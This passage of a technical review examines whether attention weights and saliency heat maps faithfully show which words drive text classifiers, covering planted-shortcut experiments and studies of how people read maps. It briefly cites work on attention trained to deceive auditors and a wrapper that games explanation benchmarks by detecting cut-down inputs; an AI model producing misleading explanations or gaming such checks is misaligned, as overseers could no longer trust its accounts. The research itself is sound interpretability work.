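Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed their own tests, and first trained BiLSTMs that gave every position the same weight. On AG News, restricted to the World and Business classes, F1 was 0.960 with these uniform weights and 0.964 with learned ones. On the newsgroup posts, it was 0.934 with uniform weights and 0.942 with learned ones. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both datasets from their later experiments. This matters for the boot story because learned attention added least on tasks like sorting news by topic.

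A network may depend on its learned attention weights even if it could have performed well without learning them. Tutek and Šnajder trained BiLSTMs with ordinary attention, then replaced the learned weights with uniform ones. F1 fell by only 2.3 points on AG News, but on the newsgroup posts it fell by 9.8 points with additive attention and by 35.2 with dot-product attention, which compares each hidden state directly with a learned vector. The newsgroup classifiers therefore depended on their learned weights, although a network trained with uniform weights from the start would have been almost as good.

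Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, which shows how much attention maps vary when nobody is trying to change them. On SST the weights were similar across networks. On the hospital records of patients without diabetes they varied widely, so it is less impressive that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights for those records. The same baseline is useful for comparing maps from before and after a network is retrained, since the new starting values may cause part of the difference.

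In their third test, they checked whether useful words get higher weights. They trained a context-free network, which processes each word separately, with attention weights fixed in advance. If weights from a BiLSTM help this network more than uniform weights do, the BiLSTM must have given more weight to words informative about the label. The table gives F1 scores. The last row uses weights from a BiLSTM that they trained to attend to other words.

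| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Context-free, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Context-free, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Context-free, weights from the ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
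| Context-free, weights from the altered BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the context-free network performed better with weights from the ordinary BiLSTM than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself. On the diabetes records, the BiLSTM's weights raised F1 from 0.404 to 0.753. Arbitrary weights could not do this, so the BiLSTM's attention contains information about which words matter for the task.

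The result is limited evidence about a single prediction for two reasons. The BiLSTM computes its weights from states that include context, so the second network gets some context when it receives them. It could learn, for instance, that a low weight on "good" means the word probably follows "not". The test also shows that the highlighted words help in finding the correct label, but not that the BiLSTM's own output depended on them.

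### A network trained to attend elsewhere

To answer their own first objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second BiLSTM to copy the first one's predictions while moving its attention away from the first one's. For each text, its loss was

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

Here ŷ_b and α_b are the original network's predicted probabilities and attention weights, and ŷ_a and α_a are those of the new network. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. KL measures how much the two sets of attention weights differ, and λ sets how strongly training pushes them apart.

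A network can be trained to make nearly the same predictions as another with very different attention weights. On IMDB, one such network had an average divergence of 0.615 from the original weights, close to the maximum of 0.69, yet its predicted probabilities differed by only 0.022 on average and its F1 was 0.905. Because the different weights came from a complete network that classified the whole test set well, the objection that no real model would produce them no longer applied. However, Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had exaggerated how easy it is to move attention without changing the output. For a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", that search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained network spread its attention over several.

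The altered networks' weights mostly worked poorly in the context-free network, as the last row of the table shows. With weights from the altered IMDB network, it scored 0.700, below the 0.863 it reached with uniform weights. Anemia was the exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute partly to a few highly predictive terms in those records. They take the poor results on the other datasets as a sign that ordinary training produces attention weights with real information about the words, and that this information is hard to reproduce in altered weights.

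However, the same figures also show that the altered IMDB network was as accurate as the original, even though its attention favoured misleading words. It must have got the information it needed from the hidden states at those positions. Ordinary training seems to make attention favour informative words, but the design of a BiLSTM doesn't require this.

Tutek and Šnajder repeated this experiment and were reluctant to draw conclusions from it. A network trained to copy another's predictions also copies its mistakes, which may push it towards the same patterns in the data. Unless we know which words justify the label, we also can't tell whether a large divergence reflects a different valid explanation or a false one.

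Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention as a possible source of plausible explanations, but they say their own results should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". The two sides therefore disagree less about faithfulness than the titles of their papers suggest.

### Removing the most attended words

Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim, that an attention weight shows the importance of the hidden state at its position, regardless of which words shaped that state. In their experiment on sentences, removing the most attended sentence usually left the label unchanged. They also trained classifiers with attention directly over words. Removing the state at the most attended word changed the label in 8 to 15 percent of texts, depending on the dataset, while removing a random state did so in about 1 percent or less. The top weight therefore marks a more influential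 position than most, but in at least 85 percent of texts the label did not depend on that position alone.

They then removed states one after another until the label changed, in four orders: by attention weight, by gradient, by the product of the two, and at random. The gradient is the slope of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight. A good ranking should change the label after few removals. Attention usually did better than the random order, but it often needed many more removals than the gradient. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order changed the label with fewer removals than the attention order in more than half of the test texts.

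The product of weight and gradient often did slightly better still. For a class score, this product equals the number of points the position adds. Serrano and Smith used a probability instead, which also depends on the other classes, but the idea is similar. A heat map of these products would therefore be specific to a class.

The gradient was less reliable for choosing a single word. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the position with the largest gradient changed the label less often than removing the position with the most attention. The gradient's advantage came from texts where changing the label required removing several positions.

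Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of a recurrent model's states before the label changed. This was surprising because the texts often had hundreds of words, and softmax attention gives most of them tiny weights. To find out why, they compared recurrent encoders with a convolutional encoder, which combines each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and with models that had no encoder and applied attention to the word vectors themselves. Labels changed much sooner with the convolutional encoder and sooner still without an encoder. In the models without an encoder, ranking by attention was generally about as good as ranking by gradient, or better.

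They concluded that a recurrent encoder spreads the signal from a few informative words over the states at many other positions. The added context helped, as the recurrent models were 3 to 6 percentage points more accurate than those without an encoder. But it also meant that the weight at a position no longer showed how much the word there mattered to the prediction.

### How spreading hides a keyword

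This spreading is the part of the dispute that matters most for telling keyword use from context use. In the boot story, suppose that attention falls on three positions, "football", "profit" and "shares". The word "football" adds 1.5 points for Sports to the state at each position, and the two business words together add 0.5 points for Business to each state. Every state then favours Sports by 1.0. Since attention weights sum to 1, the weighted average of the states also favours Sports by 1.0, however attention is divided among them.

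Masking the word "football" removes 1.5 points from every state, so the classifier favours Business by 0.5. This shows that the keyword decided the label. Shuffling the weights, moving all the attention to "shares", or removing the state at "football" and rescaling the other weights would each leave the output at 1.0, so these tests would wrongly suggest that "football" is unimportant. A map that showed "shares" in the darkest shade would also have been misleading, because it would have suggested that the classifier was using context.

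Conversely, a heat map can suggest keyword reliance when the output actually depends on the context. This happens if the state at "football" receives most of the attention but holds mostly information about profits and shares. Because an attention weight applies to the state at a position, which can include information from other words, only changing the word itself tests whether the classifier relies on it.

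In real networks the states are not all identical, but they can be close. Tutek and Šnajder measured this by applying the last layer of the classifier to one hidden state at a time. Because the weights sum to 1, the class scores before the softmax are

W s + b = Σ_t α_t (W h_t + b)

so each position has its own set of scores, and the network averages them. On AG News, a single position in an ordinary BiLSTM gave the predicted class a probability of 0.887 on average. Almost any word in the article would have been enough for the right answer. The figure was 0.811 for the newsgroup posts and 0.625 for IMDB. Tutek and Šnajder call this lateral information leakage, and from looking at individual texts they suspect that it happens mainly when the network is confident.

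These position scores can point to a keyword error. All of Tutek and Šnajder's networks classified one SST sentence as negative. Tutek and Šnajder attribute this to the word "difficult", but they did not test that explanation by replacing the word.

Leakage explains why shuffling attention weights had so little effect in Jain and Wallace's experiments. They had suspected this, because their networks compute attention from states that any word in the text can influence. Mohankumar and colleagues described the same thing geometrically, noting that if all the states in a text point in nearly the same direction, every weighted average of them does too.

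Attention weights seem to affect the prediction less as recurrent layers are added. When Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the attention weights of an AG News classifier, F1 fell by 3.9 points with one recurrent layer, 0.3 with two and 0.1 with three. They describe these results as preliminary. If the results hold more widely, the attention weights of a deep BiLSTM that classifies news by topic have almost no influence on its output.

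### Attempts to repair attention

Several groups, including those already discussed, have tried to train networks whose attention is easier to interpret, though they did not all measure the same thing. Chrysostomou and Aletras proposed task scaling in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, and Nguyen and colleagues added training penalties for attention.

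| Work | Change to the network | Tests of faithfulness | Tests of plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohankumar and colleagues | Makes the hidden states in a text differ more | Shuffled weights; removal of hidden states; attention on words sufficient for the prediction | People's preferences; attention on punctuation |
| Tutek and Šnajder | Keeps each hidden state close to its word | Shuffled and uniform weights | None with people |
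| Chrysostomou and Aletras | Adds a score for each word in the vocabulary | Deletion of words from the text | None |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Penalizes unwanted attention patterns | None | Match with words that people highlighted |

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways of making hidden states more distinct. The first alters the LSTM so that each new state is at right angles to the average of the earlier ones, by subtracting the part that points in the same direction:

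h_t = ĥ_t − [(ĥ_t · h̄_t) / (h̄_t · h̄_t)] h̄_t

where ĥ_t is the state that an ordinary LSTM would produce and h̄_t is the sum of the earlier states, which points in the same direction as their average. The second leaves the LSTM as it is and adds a penalty for similar states to the training loss.

Both versions became more sensitive to shuffled attention weights, and removing fewer states was enough to change the label. The researchers also trained a separate network to pick out a short set of words sufficient for the classifier's prediction. With the penalty, the share of attention on these words rose from 47 to 76 percent on IMDB and from 63 to 88 percent on the newsgroup posts. To judge plausibility, computer science graduates compared heat maps from the ordinary and penalized networks, and they preferred the penalized network's maps for 72 percent of the Yelp reviews.

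Two states can point in very different directions and still both contain information about "football", so distinct states do not necessarily represent single words. The penalty that makes the maps clearer may also reduce the network's use of context. An ordinary LSTM reached 89.5 percent accuracy on IMDB and 81.8 percent on SST. With the penalty, accuracy was 88.5 and 80.0 percent, about the same as for a context-free network with attention (88.3 and 80.1), so the penalty removed most or all of the accuracy that context had added on these two datasets. On Yelp, the penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, and the network remained much more accurate than the context-free one.

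Tutek and Šnajder tied the states to their words more directly. Their simplest successful method adds a penalty for the distance between each hidden state h_t and the vector e_t of the word at that position:

L_tying = (δ/T) Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖²

where T is the number of words and δ sets the strength of the penalty. Another method hides 15 percent of the words during training and makes the network restore them. Both made the output depend much more on the weights. With the distance penalty, shuffling cost 14.6 points of F1 on AG News instead of 3.9, and 43.3 points on IMDB instead of 13.4. Without shuffling, the penalty lowered F1 by about one point on each dataset. The average probability from a single position on AG News fell from 0.887 to 0.615, which is direct evidence of less leakage.

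Attaching the word vector to the hidden state was not enough to make predictions depend strongly on the attention weights. On AG News, shuffling those weights lowered such a network's score by only 2.6 points, probably because the hidden state still contained information about other words.

Tutek and Šnajder say that their methods make attention more faithful, but they define a faithful map as one that highlights the words a human reader would consider relevant. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, that is plausibility. Tutek and Šnajder's experiments do not depend on this definition. They show that, with these methods, the choice of positions affects the output, which is necessary for a faithful attention map but not sufficient. Tutek and Šnajder call their approach "by no means foolproof".

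Chrysostomou and Aletras left the states alone and gave each word in the vocabulary a score s that does not depend on context. The pooled vector becomes

c = Σ_t α_t s_t h_t

where s_t is the score of the word at position t. They tested faithfulness by deleting words from the text, which also removes the words' influence on the states at other positions. This makes it a better test for keyword reliance than removing hidden states.

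The gains depended on how they ranked the words. With additive attention and words ranked by attention times gradient, they had to delete 32 percent of the words to change the label without task scaling and 17 percent with its simplest form, averaged over five encoders and five datasets. When they ranked by attention weight alone, the share fell only from 44 to 39 percent. Deleting the single word with the most attention changed the label in 7.3 percent of texts, down from 8.4. That makes sense, because with task scaling a position's influence depends on α_t s_t, and a map of α_t leaves out s_t. Task scaling therefore hardly makes an ordinary attention heat map more faithful.

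Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that their best ranking beat three methods that don't use attention in 40 of 50 comparisons. But they applied those methods to networks without task scaling, so both the rankings and the networks differed. If a label changes after fewer deletions, the ranking may be better, or the network's labels may just change more easily. They found that task scaling also lowered the number of deletions for the other three methods in most cases, which fits the second explanation at least partly.

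Nguyen and colleagues aimed to improve only plausibility. Besides training attention on human highlighting, they tried two methods that need less human work. One penalizes the entropy of the attention weights, −Σ_t α_t log_L α_t, where L is the length of the text. The entropy is 1 when all words have equal weight and 0 when one word has all the weight, so the penalty concentrates attention on fewer words. The other method trains attention towards nouns, verbs and adjectives, and for classification it gives more weight to words that annotators had often highlighted elsewhere in the dataset.

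Both methods could make the maps look more like human highlighting, but not reliably. The word-based method had little effect on hate-speech posts, where the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another. Results with the entropy penalty were sensitive to its strength. In a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a strong penalty left "with" as the only highlighted word in a sentence about children on a rug, and performance dropped.

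Both methods would also mislead someone looking for keyword reliance, because the dark keywords may come from the penalty and not from the way the network decides. The entropy penalty produces maps with a few dark words, which is the pattern expected from a keyword shortcut. The word-based target is close to a keyword list, because in classification it favours the same words whatever their context.

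### Where the dispute stands

Later work has not given a general answer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides in 2019 relied mainly on experiments, and approaches the question mathematically instead. It also cites a 2022 argument that the value of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task. That fits the experiments above, in which altering the weights ruined a diabetes classifier but hardly affected one for news topics. Nguyen and colleagues describe attention in recurrent encoders as the most controversial case in the debate. They also found that attention maps became less plausible as the encoder contextualized words more, and expect this to limit how well their methods transfer to transformers.

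*Order in the Court* (2021) credits Jain and Wallace's critique with inspiring many of the proposed repairs, but it also asks, as Bastings and Filippova did in 2020, why researchers should try to make attention faithful when other methods already measure how much each input word matters. Nguyen and colleagues answer that attention weights are produced with every prediction, while the other methods need extra computation each time, and that training can shape attention to suit ordinary users. Those are good reasons to use attention in a product that shows explanations to the public, but they matter little to a developer investigating one wrong label, because deleting each of the seventeen words in the boot story in turn takes only seventeen more runs of the classifier.

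## Can heat maps and their readers find a keyword shortcut known to be there?

The studies of attention weights compared one measure of importance with another, because nobody knew which words had determined a classifier's labels. An experimenter can solve this problem by planting a shortcut, for example by inserting the made-up word "zorp" into some randomly chosen training stories and labeling all of them Sports. If the trained classifier labels any story containing "zorp" as Sports, regardless of its other words, "zorp" should be the darkest word in the heat map. A map that makes "goalkeeper" darker is wrong, even if it looks more sensible.

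### Three kinds of planted shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in three datasets with two classes each: the short sentences of SST-2, the IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless. The researchers used marker tokens that did not occur in the original texts, and tied them to the label in three ways:

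- Single token: one marker stands for each class, and its presence anywhere in the text decides the label.
- Token in context: the same markers decide the label only if a further special token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both markers are in the text, and whichever comes first decides the label.

Of the three shortcuts, only the single token is strictly a keyword shortcut, because the other two depend on how words combine. Real classifiers learn such combinations too. Bastings and colleagues cite BERT models trained on IMDB that largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a phrase like "3 out of 10", where the "3" alone gives no information about the film.

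To plant a shortcut, the researchers copied randomly chosen texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and labeled each copy according to the shortcut, regardless of what the text said. The copies made each dataset 20 percent larger. For the two shortcuts that need a combination of tokens, they also inserted single special tokens into some original texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not indicate the label.

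The researchers then checked that the models used the shortcut. They trained one model on the original data and another on the mixed data, then tested both on texts that all contained the shortcut. The LSTMs trained on mixed data scored at least 99.8 percent. Those trained on the original data scored 50 percent, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. The planted data lowered LSTM accuracy on ordinary test texts by at most 0.6 points, so ordinary testing again did not reveal the problem.

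Two scores measure how well a map does. Precision at k is the share of planted tokens among the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut:

precision at k = (1/N) Σ_i |T_i ∩ G_i| / k

N is the number of texts, T_i is the set of the k highest-scoring tokens in text i, and G_i is the set of planted tokens. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If the two planted tokens in a text rank first and ninth, precision is 50 percent and the rank is 9.

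### What the maps found

The LSTM in these tests was bidirectional and had an attention layer, but the researchers did not test its attention weights as a heat map. They tested four other kinds of map. Two score each word by a single gradient, using either its length or its product with the word vector. Integrated gradients average the gradients over small steps from a blank text to the real one, which helps when the gradient at the real text is close to zero. LIME runs the classifier on many copies of the text with random words masked, then fits a linear model that gives each word a score.

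The table shows precision in percent for the LSTM. Each cell gives the values for SST-2, IMDB and the Wikipedia comments, in that order. Integrated gradients used zero vectors as the baseline, and LIME used 3,000 masked copies.

| Map | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 6, 0, 3 | 10, 1, 7 | 10, 1, 6 |
| Length of gradient | 95, 100, 37 | 50, 50, 54 | 51, 52, 56 |
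| Gradient times word vector | 100, 100, 100 | 76, 35, 68 | 92, 81, 88 |
| Integrated gradients | 100, 99, 100 | 72, 67, 95 | 83, 80, 95 |
| LIME | 100, 100, 100 | 84, 66, 85 | 85, 80, 66 |

Three of the four maps found the single planted token almost every time. Gradient length did badly only on the Wikipedia comments, and even there it usually ranked the token near the top (mean rank 2). A well-chosen map can therefore reveal a keyword that decides the label by itself, at least in a BiLSTM of this kind.

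All four maps did worse when the shortcut needed two tokens. Gradient length found about half of the planted tokens, and for ordered pairs in IMDB reviews its mean rank was 50, meaning a reader would have had to go through the 50 darkest words, on average, to find both. Gradient times word vector did worst on tokens in context in IMDB reviews, with a mean rank of 212, compared with 161 for random scores. This measure can be negative, so one of the two tokens may have scored well below zero and ranked at the bottom.

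These misses make it harder to tell keyword use from context use. If a map of the boot story shows "football" dark and "boots" pale, the classifier may be using "football" alone, or it may have learned that "football boots" means Sports and the map missed "boots". On the LSTM, a map that was perfect for single tokens could still miss a third or more of the tokens in a combination.

The best map for the LSTM was among the worst for BERT. On BERT, gradient length scored at least 99 percent in seven of the nine tests and 87 and 96 percent in the other two, while gradient times word vector scored between 29 and 59 percent. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because some of its connections bypass layers. They also compare four maps of one BERT model's prediction for a film-review sentence. The word "eastwood" gets the highest score from gradient length, the lowest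 from LIME and from gradient times word vector, and a middling one from integrated gradients.

Minor settings also had large effects on precision. When the researchers averaged the coordinates of the gradient instead of taking its length, precision on the LSTM's single tokens in SST-2 fell from 95 to 28 percent. They attribute another group's low success rate to this averaging; that group found planted tokens in SST-2 no more than about 12 or 13 percent of the time. With LIME, increasing the number of masked copies from 100 to 1,000 raised precision on tokens in context in the Wikipedia comments from 58 to 84 percent.

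The scores probably overstate how well the maps work, because a marker that always decides the label is a much stronger signal than "football", which a real classifier would weigh against other clues. The researchers also tested texts in which the shortcut contradicted the original label, as "football" does in the boot story, and got very similar results. But every figure comes from a single training run.

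### Attention on planted articles

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested attention weights in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They worried that a model might ignore a planted clue if the original text also predicted the label. They had found this problem in an earlier image test with dogs and birds on matching backgrounds, where a model could do well using either the animal or the background alone.

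Their solution is to spoil the original clues. With two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A classifier that ignores the planted clue then has an expected accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

which is 50 percent when r = 0.5. If a classifier gets 97 percent of 1,000 test texts right, luck is not a realistic explanation, so it must be using the planted clue.

They applied this to 12,000 beer reviews, which they labelled positive or negative at random. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. This gives both classes a keyword that a heat map can shade. If "zorp" appears only in Sports stories, a classifier can also treat its absence as evidence for Business, and a heat map cannot shade a missing word.

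The classifier, a BiLSTM with additive attention closely modelled on Wiegreffe and Pinter's, was right more than 97 percent of the time. Only the articles were informative, so an attention map that showed the deciding words would put nearly all the weight on them. They received 8.6 percent of the weight, barely more than the 7.9 percent that an even spread would have given them based on their share of the words.

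In a second experiment, the researchers split each review in half. The articles matched the label in one half, while in the other they were either all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. The table gives the average percentage of attention over 11 training runs for both experiments, with each group's percentage of the words in brackets.

| Position of informative articles | Informative articles | Uninformative articles | Other words |
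|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3 (7.9) | None | 89.7 (92.1) |
| First half | 15.9 (4.1) | 5.9 (3.8) | 78.2 (92.1) |
| Second half | 12.0 (3.8) | 12.6 (4.1) | 75.4 (92.1) |

The informative articles got more than their share of attention, but at least three quarters of the attention went to words unrelated to the label. When the informative articles were in the second half, the uninformative ones got about as much attention, so a reader couldn't tell from the map which articles mattered.

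The likely cause is the spreading that Serrano and Smith described. The hidden state at "beer" can record that the word before it was "the", so the network can attend to "beer" without losing that information. Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their result is very clear because only one small set of words could have produced the accuracy. However, it covers only one network design and one rather artificial task.

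Rationale models first select some words and then classify the text from those words only. On the reviews with informative articles throughout, nearly all of these models selected articles almost perfectly, but one that was restricted to very few words tended to pick the opening words of the review. With uninformative articles in one half, the models still selected almost only articles, but some of those were uninformative, especially in the version that used reinforcement learning. Forcing a classifier to work from the highlighted words therefore makes the highlighting more informative, but some irrelevant words are still highlighted.

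Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a map before using it to examine a real classifier. The developer trains a similar classifier with a planted clue and checks whether the map reveals it. The results of Bastings and colleagues suggest that the test classifier should have the same design as the real one, and that the planted clue should resemble the suspected fault. A successful test with one token is weak evidence that the map will reveal a phrase.

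### How people read the shading

Even if a map passes such a test, a person still has to interpret it. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) compares attention with the words people looked at in eye-tracking data from sentiment classification. It reports that, with a word window of four, the two shared about 50 percent of words on one dataset and 40 percent on another. The overlap was greater than with random weights.

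Comparing a heat map with the words people consider important measures the map's plausibility. This comparison would wrongly give a low score to a map that reveals a planted shortcut, because a faithful map would shade the meaningless marker darkest, while a person judging the film would ignore it. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) shows that an attention map can mislead even an auditor looking for faults.

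People also misread maps that show each word's importance directly. In the main experiment of *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, 50 crowdworkers each saw 150 short English review sentences with words colored in random shades of red. They rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model on a scale from 1 to 7, which gave 7,500 ratings. A perfect reader would have based each rating only on the word's shade.

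Of several influences on the ratings, shade was by far the strongest. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment also got higher ratings than neutral words of the same shade. The researchers think participants partly answered the easier question of which words they themselves would have used. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because it was unclear why a full stop would matter. Such a reader would discount the full stops that attention maps often shade. A reader who expects "football" to cause errors may likewise see it as more important than its colour indicates.

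Participants also rated a word as more important the higher it ranked in darkness among the words in the sentence, even after the analysis controlled for the shade itself. This could distort a comparison of heat maps from before and after a word is masked. If "football" is the darkest word and "profit" the second darkest, masking "football" makes "profit" the darkest. Readers may then think "profit" has become more important, even if both maps use the same scale and its shade has not changed.

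A second experiment, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word length and sentence length, but not the effect of rank. A third, with 60 participants and 9,000 ratings, used shades computed from a real sentiment classifier by integrated gradients, and found an effect of rank again. It also tested two other displays. Bar charts removed the effect of word length but not that of rank. Adjusting the colours to compensate for expected misreadings stopped ratings from drifting over the session, but replaced the original word-length bias with another one.

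The follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, used 150 Wikipedia sentences and 100 participants. With random shades, a darker word on the left made the next word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, like "New York". A darker neighbour outside the phrase made a word seem less important. With shades from a real model, the phrase effect came from the word on the right instead, so it is uncertain which side matters. In the boot story, "football boots" is a phrase, and masking "football" could change how important "boots" looks without changing the colour of "boots".

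These participants were all laypeople rating single words. The experiments show that readers can misjudge a correct map, but not how often a developer would reach the wrong conclusion about a classifier.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help people who do not know what to look for. They worked with images, not text. Their classifiers estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, graded arthritis in X-rays of knees and identified dog breeds. They planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images for one class.

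They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to a clean image of another class changed the output to the planted class more than 85 percent of the time. For a normal model, this had to happen less than 10 percent of the time. They then compared heat maps using a visual similarity measure that gives 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

On hand X-rays with the tag, the shortcut models' maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. When the shortcut was a blurred background, similarity to the ideal map was 0.13 to 0.21. So the maps could show a visible, local shortcut when the image contained it, but they mostly failed to show one that was hard to see.

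The maps also gave false alarms. When the researchers gave tagged hand X-rays to normal models, which ignore the tag, the maps still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map for a shortcut model. Similarly, a text map may shade "football" dark because the word is unusual or prominent, even if the classifier ignores it.

The researchers compared the maps of shortcut models and normal models on images without the tag, to imitate a user who does not know the shortcut. They concluded that the maps do not reveal the fault. That conclusion is stronger than the scores support, since three of the four methods gave fairly different maps for the two models of hand X-rays, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. But a developer normally has no sound model for comparison, and the map of an image without the tag cannot highlight the tag.

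The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible shortcuts. Participants saw heat maps, concept scores, influential training images or only the model's predictions. Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on a feature the user named and collected examples of. The table gives the median ratings.

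| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Even with no explanation to look at, people who knew about possible shortcuts gave the normal model a median of 3 instead of 4.

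People who saw heat maps gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw only its predictions. The maps made them more cautious, but they did not reject the model, and warning them about possible shortcuts did not change the median. Only participants who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected it. Someone has to name a feature before it can be scored, so concept scores can only test for shortcuts that someone already suspects.

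*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is less pessimistic. It proposes a common way to compare kinds of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective. Text may also be easier than images in one respect, because a keyword is always visible. A shortcut based on writing style or length would be more like the blurred background, because there would be no single word to shade.

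When a user already suspects a visible shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues recommend taking inputs that contain it and drawing maps for the class it points to. To check "football", a developer would choose stories containing the word, including some whose correct label is Business, and draw maps for the Sports score. Drawing the same maps for a classifier known not to use the word also helps, because of the false alarms.

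Someone with no suspect has a much harder search. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortcut word occurs in 1 percent of documents. The chance that at least one of n randomly chosen maps contains it is

1 − 0.99^n

which is 39 percent for 50 maps. It takes about 300 maps to reach 95 percent. The reader must then notice that something is wrong. A meaningless marker at the top of a map is conspicuous, but a dark "football" in a correctly labelled match report looks just as it should. Reading maps of misclassified documents improves the odds, since that is where the word looks out of place.

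### Choosing which example to show

A single published map is usually one that somebody chose, and even a useless method produces some good maps. Random scores ranked the single planted token first in 6 percent of the SST-2 texts that Bastings and colleagues tested. With 1,000 such texts, an author could choose from about 60 maps in which random shading appears to have found the shortcut.

The author can also choose the training run and the kind of map. Five runs and four kinds of map give 20 pictures of the same sentence. If each had an independent 6 percent chance of looking right, the chance that at least one did would be 71 percent. Maps of the same sentence are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide, but "eastwood" shows how much the maps can differ.

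In Zhou and colleagues' first run with informative articles in the first half of the reviews, the attention weight was concentrated on exactly those articles. They trained the network ten more times and the pattern did not persist, so the first map alone, though genuine, would have been very misleading. Across the 11 runs, the average share of attention on the informative articles was 15.9 percent with a standard deviation of 25.7, which would fit one run at about 93 percent and ten averaging about 8.

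An author can avoid most of this by drawing the examples at random before seeing any maps and printing the failures along with the successes. One hand-picked example shows only that the suspected word is darkest in at least one map, but twenty random examples are enough to give a useful idea of how often this happens. If the word is darkest in all twenty, it is probably darkest in more than 86 percent of the whole collection, because a share of 86 percent would produce that result only about 5 percent of the time.

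## Which other tests tell keyword use from context use?

A heat map shows how a classifier handled one text, and readers have to guess how it would handle another. Changing the text and running the classifier again removes much of the guesswork. A developer can remove either "football" or the profit warning, shuffle the story's words, or replace "football" with another word.

### Keywords only and context only

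A keyword-only test keeps the label-specific keywords and removes or neutralises everything else. A context-only test does the opposite. If a classifier relies on keywords, its output should change little when it gets only the keywords and a lot when it gets only the context.

Two standard measures express these changes as numbers. They come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of datasets in which people marked the snippets that support each label. In their usual form, with p(x) for the probability of the predicted class given the full text x, and r for a selected set of words, they are

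sufficiency = p(x) − p(r), and comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

A sufficiency near or below zero means the selected words, r, are enough for the prediction. A high comprehensiveness means the prediction depended on them. Researchers usually choose the darkest words in a heat map as r, which tests the map. If r is a keyword list fixed in advance, researchers can use the same two numbers to test the classifier's reliance on keywords.

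If "football" is the only informative word left, Sports is the best available answer, even for a classifier that uses context well. A confident answer to the keywords alone is therefore not a fault in itself. The context-only test avoids this problem, but it needs a complete list of keywords, because any keyword missing from the list stays in the text. Both tests also produce texts unlike the training data, with the placeholder effects described earlier.

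These effects can badly distort the scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) used a wrapper that changes a classifier's output only when it detects that a text has been cut down. On one dataset, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 on complete texts stayed at 58.2.

Ordinary training can also shift the scores. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) added a penalty against stereotypes when training LegalBERT, a transformer for legal text. Sufficiency got worse in all five training runs, while classification performance stayed the same. A penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect, so the penalty's content was not the cause. A difference in sufficiency between two networks is therefore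 weak evidence that one relies more on keywords.

### Shuffled words

One test is to shuffle the words in a text, which keeps every word but destroys the order. A classifier that only adds up the contributions of individual words gives nearly the same output on the shuffled text, as the GRU trained on Yelp reviews did.

*Out of Order* (2020) measured the effect on BERT-type models, using examples that they had classified correctly in the original order. With two equally common labels, its scores match

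sensitivity = (100 − a) / 50

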